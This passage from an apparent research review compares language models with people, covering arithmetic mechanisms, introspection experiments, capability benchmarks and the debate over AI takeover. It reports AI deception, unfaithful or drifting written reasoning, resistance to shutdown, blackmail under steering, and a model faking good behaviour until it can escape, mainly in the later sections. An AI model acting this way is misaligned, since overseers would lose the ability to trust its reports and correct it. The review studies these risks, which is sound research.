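Evidence for an internal carry is much weaker. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used probes to read the carry from the activity of Olmo 3 7B. But when Dalton altered the activity to make the model continue as if the carry were different, the most successful method produced the predicted answer in only 12.5% of 64 test sums. The model may not use a carry in this form, or the interventions may have missed it.

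Human data influenced these mechanisms. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit numbers written in base ten, and a model trained on text that used base eight would presumably develop circles with different periods. But the models did not learn to add digit by digit as people do, perhaps partly because their tokenizers combine several digits into one token.

A language model can use the same machinery for problems that people would not treat as sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, which a person might count around to reach February. Llama instead added 8 and 6 in base ten and converted 14 back into a month, using 28 neurons that it also used for ordinary addition.

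### A false account of the sum

After Claude answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got there. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. A trace of that conversation showed the same two paths as before, so Claude had not used the method it described.

Lindsey and colleagues write that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned the explanation by imitating people's written descriptions of carrying the 1. It learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever method produced them. The explanation is therefore more human-like than the calculation it is supposed to describe.

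People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. But people who add on paper and say they carried the 1 are right, because they took that step deliberately and can see it on the page. They could say much less about how "15" came to mind when they saw 6 and 9.

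A model that writes out its steps is more comparable to a person adding with pencil and paper. Dalton tested three versions of Olmo, from successive stages of post-training, on sums of up to six digits. Only the last version, which had been through reinforcement learning, was significantly more accurate when it wrote out its steps (by 6.2 percentage points), though its gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. Preventing the last version from using its own statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking random passages did. So a carry that the model has written down can affect its later predictions, just as a written carry affects a person's later steps.

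### Can models detect their own internal states?

Claude could describe addition from human text without examining itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore asked about something the model could not have learned from any text. Lindsey made a vector for a word such as "bread", much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for each emotion, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output.

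Other researchers have repeated the experiment with open models. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500.

| Model | Source | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (best settings) | Lindsey | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
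| Qwen3 235B (best layer for each figure) | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (best layer) | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (weak injection) | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

A model can mention an injected concept while denying that it detects one. After an injection of "ocean", Claude answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect something unusual without identifying it, then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something has happened in their minds and invent the details.

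Some apparent detections may reflect a tendency to say "yes". At one strong setting, Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, though it reported injected thoughts more often. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this tendency explained essentially the whole effect in small open models. This explanation is less likely for Gemma, in which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced a circuit that responds to disturbances by switching off a default "no".

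Pretraining on human descriptions of inner life was not enough to produce this ability. Gemma's base model produced reports of noticing a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a second model, OLMo, accurate detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, although that training was not designed to teach it.

Post-training can also hide the ability. Removing the internal pattern behind Gemma's refusals raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. A model's denial that it has an internal state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain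 state changed a model's behaviour, but the rate at which the model reported the state almost never exceeded the rate in control tests.

Noticing an artificial disturbance is also much easier than explaining a calculation. None of these experiments is evidence that Claude could have identified the two paths it used to get 95 through introspection.

### Written reasoning and its drift from ordinary language

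Current models often reason in writing before they answer, which gives people more to check than an explanation made up afterwards. But the written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) cites work in which answers stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or corrupted it. Written steps seem to matter more on hard problems, where a model cannot reach the answer without them.

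Reinforcement learning may also make the writing harder to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that training on outcomes alone gives a model no incentive to remain legible. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this into mathematics. If only the final answer earns a reward, the expected reward for a question is

Σ *p*(reasoning | question) × *p*(correct answer | question, reasoning),

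where the sum covers every possible reasoning text. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a person could understand that text. Sullivan and Koller proved that such training permits unlimited drift from human language, whereas training on a fixed set of examples limits it.

There are signs of drift in practice, though the proof shows only that it is possible. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalising this made the text more readable but lowered performance. The evaluation organisation METR found fragments such as "Ear illusions." in GPT-5's reasoning. In earlier work that Sullivan and Koller cite, removing illegible passages from models' reasoning made their answers considerably worse, so the passages were apparently useful. In their own experiments, Sullivan and Koller found more drift when a model had to learn a task that its base model could not do.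 Models trained separately from the same starting model drifted in different ways, so one may not be able to read another's reasoning.

They also proved that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and inferred that a model may have to become less legible to become more capable. The theorem only weakly supports this inference. Its measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that reasons in plain English but becomes more certain of its answers also counts as drifting. The penalty's effect on R1-Zero is better evidence of a trade-off, though it comes from a single model.

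### Checking an explanation

Claude's false account of how it adds did no harm, because anyone can check the sum. A false account would matter more if a bank's assistant rejected a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but gave low income as the reason. That explanation might be exactly what an honest loan officer would write when rejecting someone for low income.

The bank can test the explanation by editing a copy of the application. If income was the reason, raising it should change the decision, and changing only the postcode should not. This test needs no access to the model's internal activity, but it covers only the causes someone thinks to vary. Tracing the mechanism could reveal a cause nobody suspected, but it currently takes specialists a lot of work for each prompt and often fails, so developers cannot rely on it for every decision a model makes.

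## Uneven ability across tasks

Claude described its method of addition wrongly but still got the sum right. Most users care less about a model's methods than about which tasks it can do, and their experience with people can mislead them about that too. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A few days later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that models from several companies had failed to count the coffee mugs without steam rising from them in a picture. Researchers call a model's capabilities jagged when it is very good at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder.

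### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken professionals more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with what a professional delivered. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

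The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). The index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people, so it covers only part of what freelancers do.

A score of 41.3% is weak evidence of uneven ability, because no single person could complete most of these projects either. Each project compares the AI with a different specialist, and an architect would probably fail at the animation work. Tasks that nearly every adult can do are a better test.

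### Easy for people, hard for the best models

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) uses 522 questions about pictures and short videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly, and GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6% correctly. Scale Labs, which publishes the rankings, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53%, the model misjudged something visible, and in 41% it failed to infer something the picture only implied, such as a motive. Only 5% were failures of logic, in which the model drew a wrong conclusion from correct facts. When five or more models missed the same question, typically 80% of them missed it for the same reason, so models from different companies share these weaknesses.

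For *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) made 125 puzzles like those websites use to block bots. In one, the player drags a sofa around the corner of a corridor, turning it when it gets stuck. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 16 models, solved 74.1%. The strongest models failed mostly because they misread the screen, even when it showed the result of their own last move. Neither study tested Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

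Kelly and colleagues' exam is harder to interpret. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of its elementary questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on closely related versions of a question. Part of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had already failed, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in general.

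Examples of this kind go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), the record was 7.8% until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, or 98.6% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported that people averaged 96.1% on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%. Newer models may do better.

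### A profile based on human intelligence tests

A list of failures depends on which tasks someone thought to try. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models more systematically, on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 represents a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

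| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from a conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues aptly compare this to amnesia. Some people with brain damage can talk, reason and calculate but cannot form new memories, though this is very unusual.

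Developers work around the weakness by putting long records into the prompt or letting the model search for information. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can hide the gap. They can be very effective. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% with one, although it had to remember only one game, not weeks of work with a colleague. The GPT-5 scores are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better on several of the ten abilities.

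### The general factor in people and in models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single score per person that accounts for as much of the shared variation as possible. In the simplest case, where every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the largest such factor accounts for

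share of variation = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.45 between them, the factor accounts for about 50% of the variance. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 8%. The factor is a statistical pattern and may not correspond to any one thing in the brain, since tests that draw on overlapping skills would also produce it. But it helps explain why people feel justified in guessing that someone good at algebra will also understand a contract.

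The pattern is even stronger in models. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, with a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a general factor that accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten tests. An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), instead found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and skill at predicting text.

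These results might suggest that models are less jagged than people, but a correlation across models means something different. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists test people from a natural population, whereas developers design each new model to improve on the last. An invented example shows what this can do:

| Model | Year | Law test | Coding test |
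|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2022 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, scores on the law and coding tests have a correlation of 0.95. But within each year, the model that is better at law is worse at coding, so someone choosing between C and D would be wrong to infer skill at one task from skill at the other. Krakauer adds that scores can also rise together because models learn from much of the same text and developers tune them to well-known tests.

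The general factor also depends on which tests are used. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, including several areas where GPT-5 was weak. Correlations also don't depend on how high the scores are. If every model scores zero on a test of storing new memories, the scores don't vary, so the test can't weaken the general factor, however serious the gap is. There can therefore be a strong general factor across models even when each model's abilities are very uneven.

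The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish a trend.

### Human difficulty as a predictor

Uneven ability would be manageable if models failed mainly on tasks that people find hard. METR reported in 2025 that the time a task takes skilled people is a good predictor of whether a model will complete it. Models at the time nearly always completed tasks that took people a few minutes, but rarely completed those that took several hours. METR summarises each model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

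In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that the models they tested also did better on items that people find easier. But even the larger and more heavily trained models kept making errors on the easiest items, so users still had to check answers at every level of difficulty.

The two findings are compatible, because a measure that predicts success well on average can still be wrong about individual tasks. Suppose a model completes 95% of five-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The time a task takes a person then predicts the model's success well, but the model still fails one short task in twenty, perhaps including some that no competent person would fail. METR's tasks also came largely from software and related technical work, where models have had a lot of training, so the same relationship may not hold for tasks such as judging whether a sofa will fit through a door.

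On unfamiliar subjects, how hard a question is for people can fail to predict how well a model will do. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on quiz questions graded from beginner to expert. On the topics the models knew least about, people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, while the models stayed close to random guessing at every level. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' failures in mathematics with the error rates of a whole national cohort on South Korea's university entrance exam. The match was closer for some families of models than for others, and extra computation for reasoning changed which problems a model solved as well as how many.

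### Why ability is uneven

The quiz results suggest that uneven training data is one cause. A person who has never studied a sport can often work out the answer to a beginner's question from experience of similar games, whereas a model may depend more on how much has been written about that sport. Models also need more data because they learn inefficiently. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

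Ding and colleagues provide experimental evidence that practice matters. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 correct solutions to newly generated versions of their puzzles. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of the much stronger Kimi K3, and it improved by 9.9 points on a separate test that used videos of real rooms. They did not change the part of the network that processes images, so the model must have learned to make better use of visual information it already received. It still scored far below people, who achieved 94.1% without 55,000 examples.

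Another proposed cause is that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as it can for a proof but not for a kitchen design. This would explain why AI has advanced so much faster in mathematics than in freelance work. It also means progress on one kind of checkable problem may not spread far. Claude Opus 5's record gain on ARC-AGI-3 carried over only partly to Witness, a separate puzzle test. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* describes this partial transfer as consistent with training on similar puzzles.

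Models lack bodies, which may explain why they rate words for movement so poorly and probably contributes to their trouble with space. Putting a model into a robot does not immediately solve this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a success rate of only 12% for robots on real household tasks. Weak memory across sessions affects performance more directly, because an assistant that cannot retain last month's corrections may repeat the same mistake. Some gaps have narrower technical causes. Models miscount letters because of the format of their input, and they fail to recall facts in reverse because of the order in which they saw them in training.

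### Would people look jagged on other tests?

One reply is that human ability looks even only because people designed the tests. Intelligence tests measure differences between people, so they leave out what nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a friend's face, and what nobody can do, such as reading a thousand pages in a minute. If AI systems designed an exam around their own strengths, it might cover translation between fifty languages and recall of obscure chemical data. People would score zero on most of it but do well on any questions about everyday objects such as mugs and sofas, so human ability would look uneven.

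The reply is right that "jagged" describes a comparison, not a defect in the model. Some of the tests above also exaggerate the unevenness by selecting for it, as Kelly and colleagues did when they kept questions that a model had failed. But models are still hard to predict, because people base their expectations on other people, and a person who can do research in number theory can also count mugs. By that standard the profile is alien, though its causes are fairly ordinary. People might find it easier to guess the abilities of an extraterrestrial that had a body and a lasting memory.

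### What a qualification leaves out

Human qualifications assume that candidates have ordinary human abilities. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives the example of the bar exam, which predicts that a student will make a competent lawyer because its designers had human candidates in mind. They didn't need to test whether candidates could remember a client's instructions the next day or notice that a witness looked frightened. A model can pass the same exam without either ability, so passing is much weaker evidence that it can do the job.

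For alignment, this means that developers and customers should not trust a model with one task because it does another well, even if the same person would be good at both. A model that writes secure software may be unfit to monitor a building site through cameras. They also can't count on the model to warn them, since human experts usually know the limits of their competence better than current models do, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. It is safer to test a model on the job it will do, including the easiest parts, and to repeat each test with small variations.

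The opposite mistake could be more dangerous. A model's weakness at reading pictures is poor evidence of how well it can find flaws in software, but someone who has watched it miscount mugs may conclude that it is too stupid to do serious harm and give it access to a company's network without much supervision.

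## What likeness and difference imply for alignment

What an AI system would do with access to a company's network depends on its motives as well as its abilities. A motive here is whatever a system tends to bring about or avoid across many situations. A system could resemble people in its behaviour, representations and even mechanisms, yet have different motives.

"Human-like" is also ambiguous when it describes a motive. Carlsmith applies it to any motive built from human concepts. By that definition, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have a human-like motive if it understood paperclips as people do, although no person has that motive. Much of the alignment debate is about whether a system that shares people's concepts is likely to share, or at least respect, their aims.

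### A tangle of alien drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Carlsmith restates the core of their case in three premises. The first is that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour. The second is that people would therefore consider the world it most wants almost worthless. The third is that a superintelligence could take over and create that world.

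Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes. Selection made people want things that used to have that result, such as sweet food and sex, rather than making them want to pass on genes. People now also satisfy those wants using calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

*IABIED Book Review*, which summarises the book's case, adds an experiment from 2022. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, but always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Running to the end and collecting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour the intended goal. This is good evidence that training can produce the wrong goal, but weak evidence that the goal will be alien, because anyone who had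 seen the training levels could have guessed that the AI might learn to run to the end.

The first premise would gain support if researchers found models pursuing goals that nobody could connect to their training or to human writing. Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that he knew of no especially worrying case of this. Models had deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving. He still finds the premise plausible, partly because some models' written reasoning seemed to him to come from a "strange, alien mind".

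In *If AIs are trained on human data*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such training gives human concepts a better chance of mattering to an AI, but think it doesn't help much. They compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors corrected, instead of all of Shakespeare. The monkeys would be vastly more likely to succeed, but their chances would still be astronomically small.

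The comparison with monkeys typing at random shows that a huge advantage can still be too small, but it doesn't show that this one is. Unlike random typing, training corrects a model at every step, and it has already produced assistants that are helpful most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that strange machinery produces the helpfulness, and they mention chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. Flattery, a familiar human failing, might explain that behaviour just as well.

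### Predicting people without being like them

Yudkowsky and Soares expect so little from human data partly because, according to their website's page on Chapter 2, predicting many individuals takes different machinery from being one person. Yudkowsky (2023) had argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can choose 53 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,233. A model is given 3,233 before the factors, so it has to factor the number to predict what comes next.

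Predicting mistakes is also different from making them. An actress who plays someone perfectly reproduces that person's errors, but she has to work out which errors they would make, and she doesn't have to be prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs thought like humans, because their task is different and harder.

Some of the evidence on mechanism suggests that a model can behave like a person while working differently inside. Maia-2, a chess model, blunders like a beginner even though it encodes the threats a beginner overlooks, and Claude describes addition as people do but calculates differently. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Human Values Are Contingent*, observing that a submarine moves through water without swimming.

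The argument is less convincing about motives. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that it shows only that GPTs are trained to predict, not that the finished network is a predictor rather than an imitator. An actress has aims of her own because she has a life outside the theatre, but pretraining rewards only prediction. The actress analogy therefore shows that a network could have aims different from its character's, but it doesn't explain where those aims would come from.

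Post-training is a more likely source of aims that belong to the model rather than to the character it plays, because it rewards results. Another way to look for such an aim is to check whether it persists when the model plays different characters, especially ones who would not share it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a user's coin flip, it tends to choose the harmless outcome, a mild example of a preference that extends beyond the assistant's own lines. But we would expect the assistant to have that preference, so it gives no sign of a stranger aim.

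### Concepts that exist before motives form

Carlsmith thinks the comparison with natural selection leaves out an important difference, which is that a language model learns concepts of honesty and helpfulness during pretraining, before developers start to shape its behavior. Early humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness (the spread of their genes through descendants and other relatives), so natural selection could not have made them want it. Rewarding a model for honest answers may strengthen its use of a concept it already has, so it need not develop a crude substitute.

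This reply depends on likeness in representation and on timing. Researchers can test the timing by looking for the concept in copies of a model saved during pretraining. They can test the concept's influence by changing its activity in the finished assistant and checking whether the assistant's decisions change. The experiments on emergent misalignment are encouraging here, since the "toxic persona" feature affected a model's behavior on many subjects. However, Carlsmith warns that researchers who look inside models may mostly notice the representations they can understand.

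The reply should weaken as developers rely less on human data. AlphaZero found useful concepts without any human games, so a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning could build its motives from concepts it learns from its tasks.

A more immediate difficulty is that human writing also contains concepts that developers do not want a model to act on. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suspects that an AI would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. The AI can observe a listener's immediate reaction, which is affected by how a statement comes across. If an assistant tells a customer that a repair will take two weeks, someone rating the answer may be unable to check it, and would then rate a convincing lie as highly as the truth. Honesty and the appearance of honesty are both human concepts, and the reward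 may not distinguish between them, just as it did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

### Knowing a value and caring about it

Writers on AI risk often make a related point with a genie who knows exactly what a wish means but doesn't care. An AI could likewise explain why people value privacy and still take their files without permission. High scores on ethics questions are therefore evidence that a model understands human values, but not that it cares about them. Carlsmith accepts this distinction, but argues that if a model understands a value early, training is more likely to make it care about that value.

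A model's choices are better evidence of its values than its explanations are, particularly when acting on a value means giving up something else it was trained to pursue. Critics and optimists disagree about how much to infer from good choices. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat failures, such as the threats Microsoft's Bing chatbot made in 2023 under the name Sydney, as evidence that alignment is hard, while ignoring how rare such failures have been. One reader of his essay replied that Yudkowsky and Soares already expected good behaviour at this stage. An AI that cared only about reward would behave well for as long as people could control it.

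Both are partly right, because the value of the evidence depends on the alternative. For each test that a model passes, the odds that it cares change by the factor

*p*(passes | cares) / *p*(passes | does not care).

Suppose a model that cares passes 99% of tests in unfamiliar situations, while a model with a crude substitute for the value passes 66%. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a model cares, rather than having the substitute, by 1.5, and ten independent passes multiply them by nearly 58. But an AI that understands the tests and is waiting for a chance to escape may also pass 99% of them, in which case no number of passes would change the odds that a model cares rather than deceives. Good behaviour in new situations is therefore evidence against a crude motive but not against patient deception. To detect deception, researchers would need evidence from inside the model, or tests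 that it could not distinguish from a real opportunity to escape.

### How exact the values would have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares think the result would probably be terrible even if an AI cared about some of the right things. This claim is known as the fragility of value. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty, and so might find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

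An invented example shows why more power makes the missing value matter more. Let *h* be the effort that goes into happiness and *n* the effort that goes into novelty, with 100 units to divide between them, and suppose people value the outcome at

value = *h* × *n*.

People would choose 50 units of each, for a value of 50 × 50 = 2,500. An AI that maximizes only happiness but can move only five units would leave 55 and 45, for a value of 55 × 45 = 2,475, a loss of 1%. With full control, it would choose 100 and 0, for a value of zero. If people valued the sum *h* + *n* instead, the AI's choice would not reduce the value. Fragility is therefore most serious when losing one good spoils the others, as endless repetition might spoil even a perfect day.

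Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a superintelligence would leave people a small share of the universe because it cared about them a little. Its other preferences could distort how it acted on that care. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that cause agonising deaths, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise change humans to suit itself. A preference for "free people getting what they want" could also go wrong in many ways. For example, the AI might grant every wish, including a wish to destroy humanity, or count nematode worms as people.

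*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* says that alien civilisations and minds unlike ours would be welcome. The fear it describes is of a universe with nobody in it to enjoy anything.

Carlsmith accepts a broad version of value fragility for the sake of argument, but has not seen anyone justify it rigorously. He points out that the usual reasoning also implies small differences between people's values would be disastrous if one person's values governed everything. Most discussions also assume a single, unchecked optimiser. The claim has clear exceptions, such as an AI that cares about how things go by others' standards.

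Evidence that AIs and humans share concepts cannot settle this argument, because the argument requires their motives to match very closely. But researchers could study how outcomes change when a system pursues a slightly wrong goal as its options increase. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system lacking only the human desire for novelty would be an unrealistically good outcome, since engineers who could get that close could probably fix the rest. They expect today's methods to produce motives much further from human ones.

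### Following instructions with strange motives

Carlsmith's main disagreement is over what developers should try to build. Yudkowsky calls an AI "sovereign" if its values are good enough for people to let it optimise the whole future with no way to stop it. He calls an AI "corrigible" if its values are imperfect but it still doesn't take over. Carlsmith agrees that current methods cannot produce a safe sovereign. He thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, resist shutdown or otherwise go rogue. He thinks such AIs might be safe even if their motives are alien.

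Carlsmith argues that a refusal applies to actions, not to whole futures. An honest person may refuse to lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. They are not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, so their honesty gives them no reason to take over the world. Carlsmith then imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases without either being dangerous. In his comparison with image classifiers, recognising an unfamiliar cat requires a less exact concept than creating the most cat-like picture possible.

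This also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. If an AI had 100 independent drives, each with a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was insatiable would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Carlsmith replies that an insatiable drive gives the AI only some reason to take over, which its other motives or the risk of failure could outweigh. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence could take over with almost no effort or risk. Carlsmith thinks this is less likely to be true of the earlier systems that could help with alignment research.

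The argument requires likeness only in behaviour, and only in the dangerous situations that an AI will face. The best evidence would come from training models on one range of situations and testing whether they still follow instructions in very different ones. Carlsmith notes that nobody has shown that slightly wrong corrigibility usually leads to catastrophe, which is what the fragility argument claims about slightly wrong values. Nobody has shown that corrigibility is robust either, and researchers cannot safely test it by giving an AI a real chance to take over.

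Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, makes several concessions:

- Alien motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation.
- His argument gives no extra protection against an AI that fakes good behaviour during tests.
- Developers will want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, and a capable one may find a harmful plan that its rules don't cover. If it may not lie, for example, it may gain power without lying.
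- A rule with too little weight will give way under pressure, but one with too much could make the AI useless, because it would avoid any action with the slightest chance of breaking the rule.

He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in a superintelligence, and wants earlier AIs to help find an alternative.

The reader who defended Yudkowsky and Soares thinks the third concession is more damaging than Carlsmith allows. In Carlsmith's plan, the AI's pursuit of its task conflicts with its rules, whereas corrigibility originally meant a design without that conflict. An AI told to complete a project may treat an order to stop as one more obstacle. The reader also doubts that current training would make following the rules one of the AI's deep motivations. People sometimes keep to their principles because they want to be a certain kind of person, but an AI rewarded mainly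 for results might learn only superficial restraint. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model still refuses when the task becomes more rewarding and new ways around the rule appear.

### The dangers of human motives

Making an AI's motives more human would not necessarily make it safer, because people lie, take revenge and seek power. Most people resist being killed or brainwashed. An AI that felt the same way about shutdown and retraining would resist both, which could undermine the control that Carlsmith wants to keep. He adds that, on the standard argument for expecting AI takeover, even an AI with perfect long-term values would have reason to take over, because power would help it promote those values, though it would use the power well.

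This objection applies to likeness in motive, including ordinary human motives. Claude used blackmail more often when researchers strengthened its "desperate" vector, which suggests that models can reproduce at least the behaviour associated with such motives. The objection would be weaker if training could reliably remove ambition and resentment while preserving kindness.

Human-like faults have the advantage of being familiar. People know that an employee who controls the accounts may be tempted to steal, so they arrange audits. But audits work partly because the employee cannot overpower the auditors. Byrnes worries that human decency may also depend on such a balance of power. He notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might have plans that it could carry out with practically no chance of being caught.

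Evidence from history is limited, since no ruler has had that much power. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, but Lee did not have absolute power. Byrnes also thinks his own honesty comes mainly from pride in being honest, since he dislikes the thought of lying even to someone who wouldn't mind. That kind of pride might survive without any risk of being caught.

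### Building social drives deliberately

Byrnes therefore wants to use only some human motives as a starting point. He is planning for a hypothetical AI that learns roughly as the human brain does, not for today's language models. Its programmers would write a reward function, the part of the code that determines which experiences count as good or bad. Any likeness to people would come mainly from this function, whereas a language model's likeness comes from predicting human text.

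In Byrnes's account, four innate rewards explain much of human social behaviour. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you, and eventually leads to pride in one's own character. The other two, which Byrnes would leave out of an AI, make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to provoke enemies.

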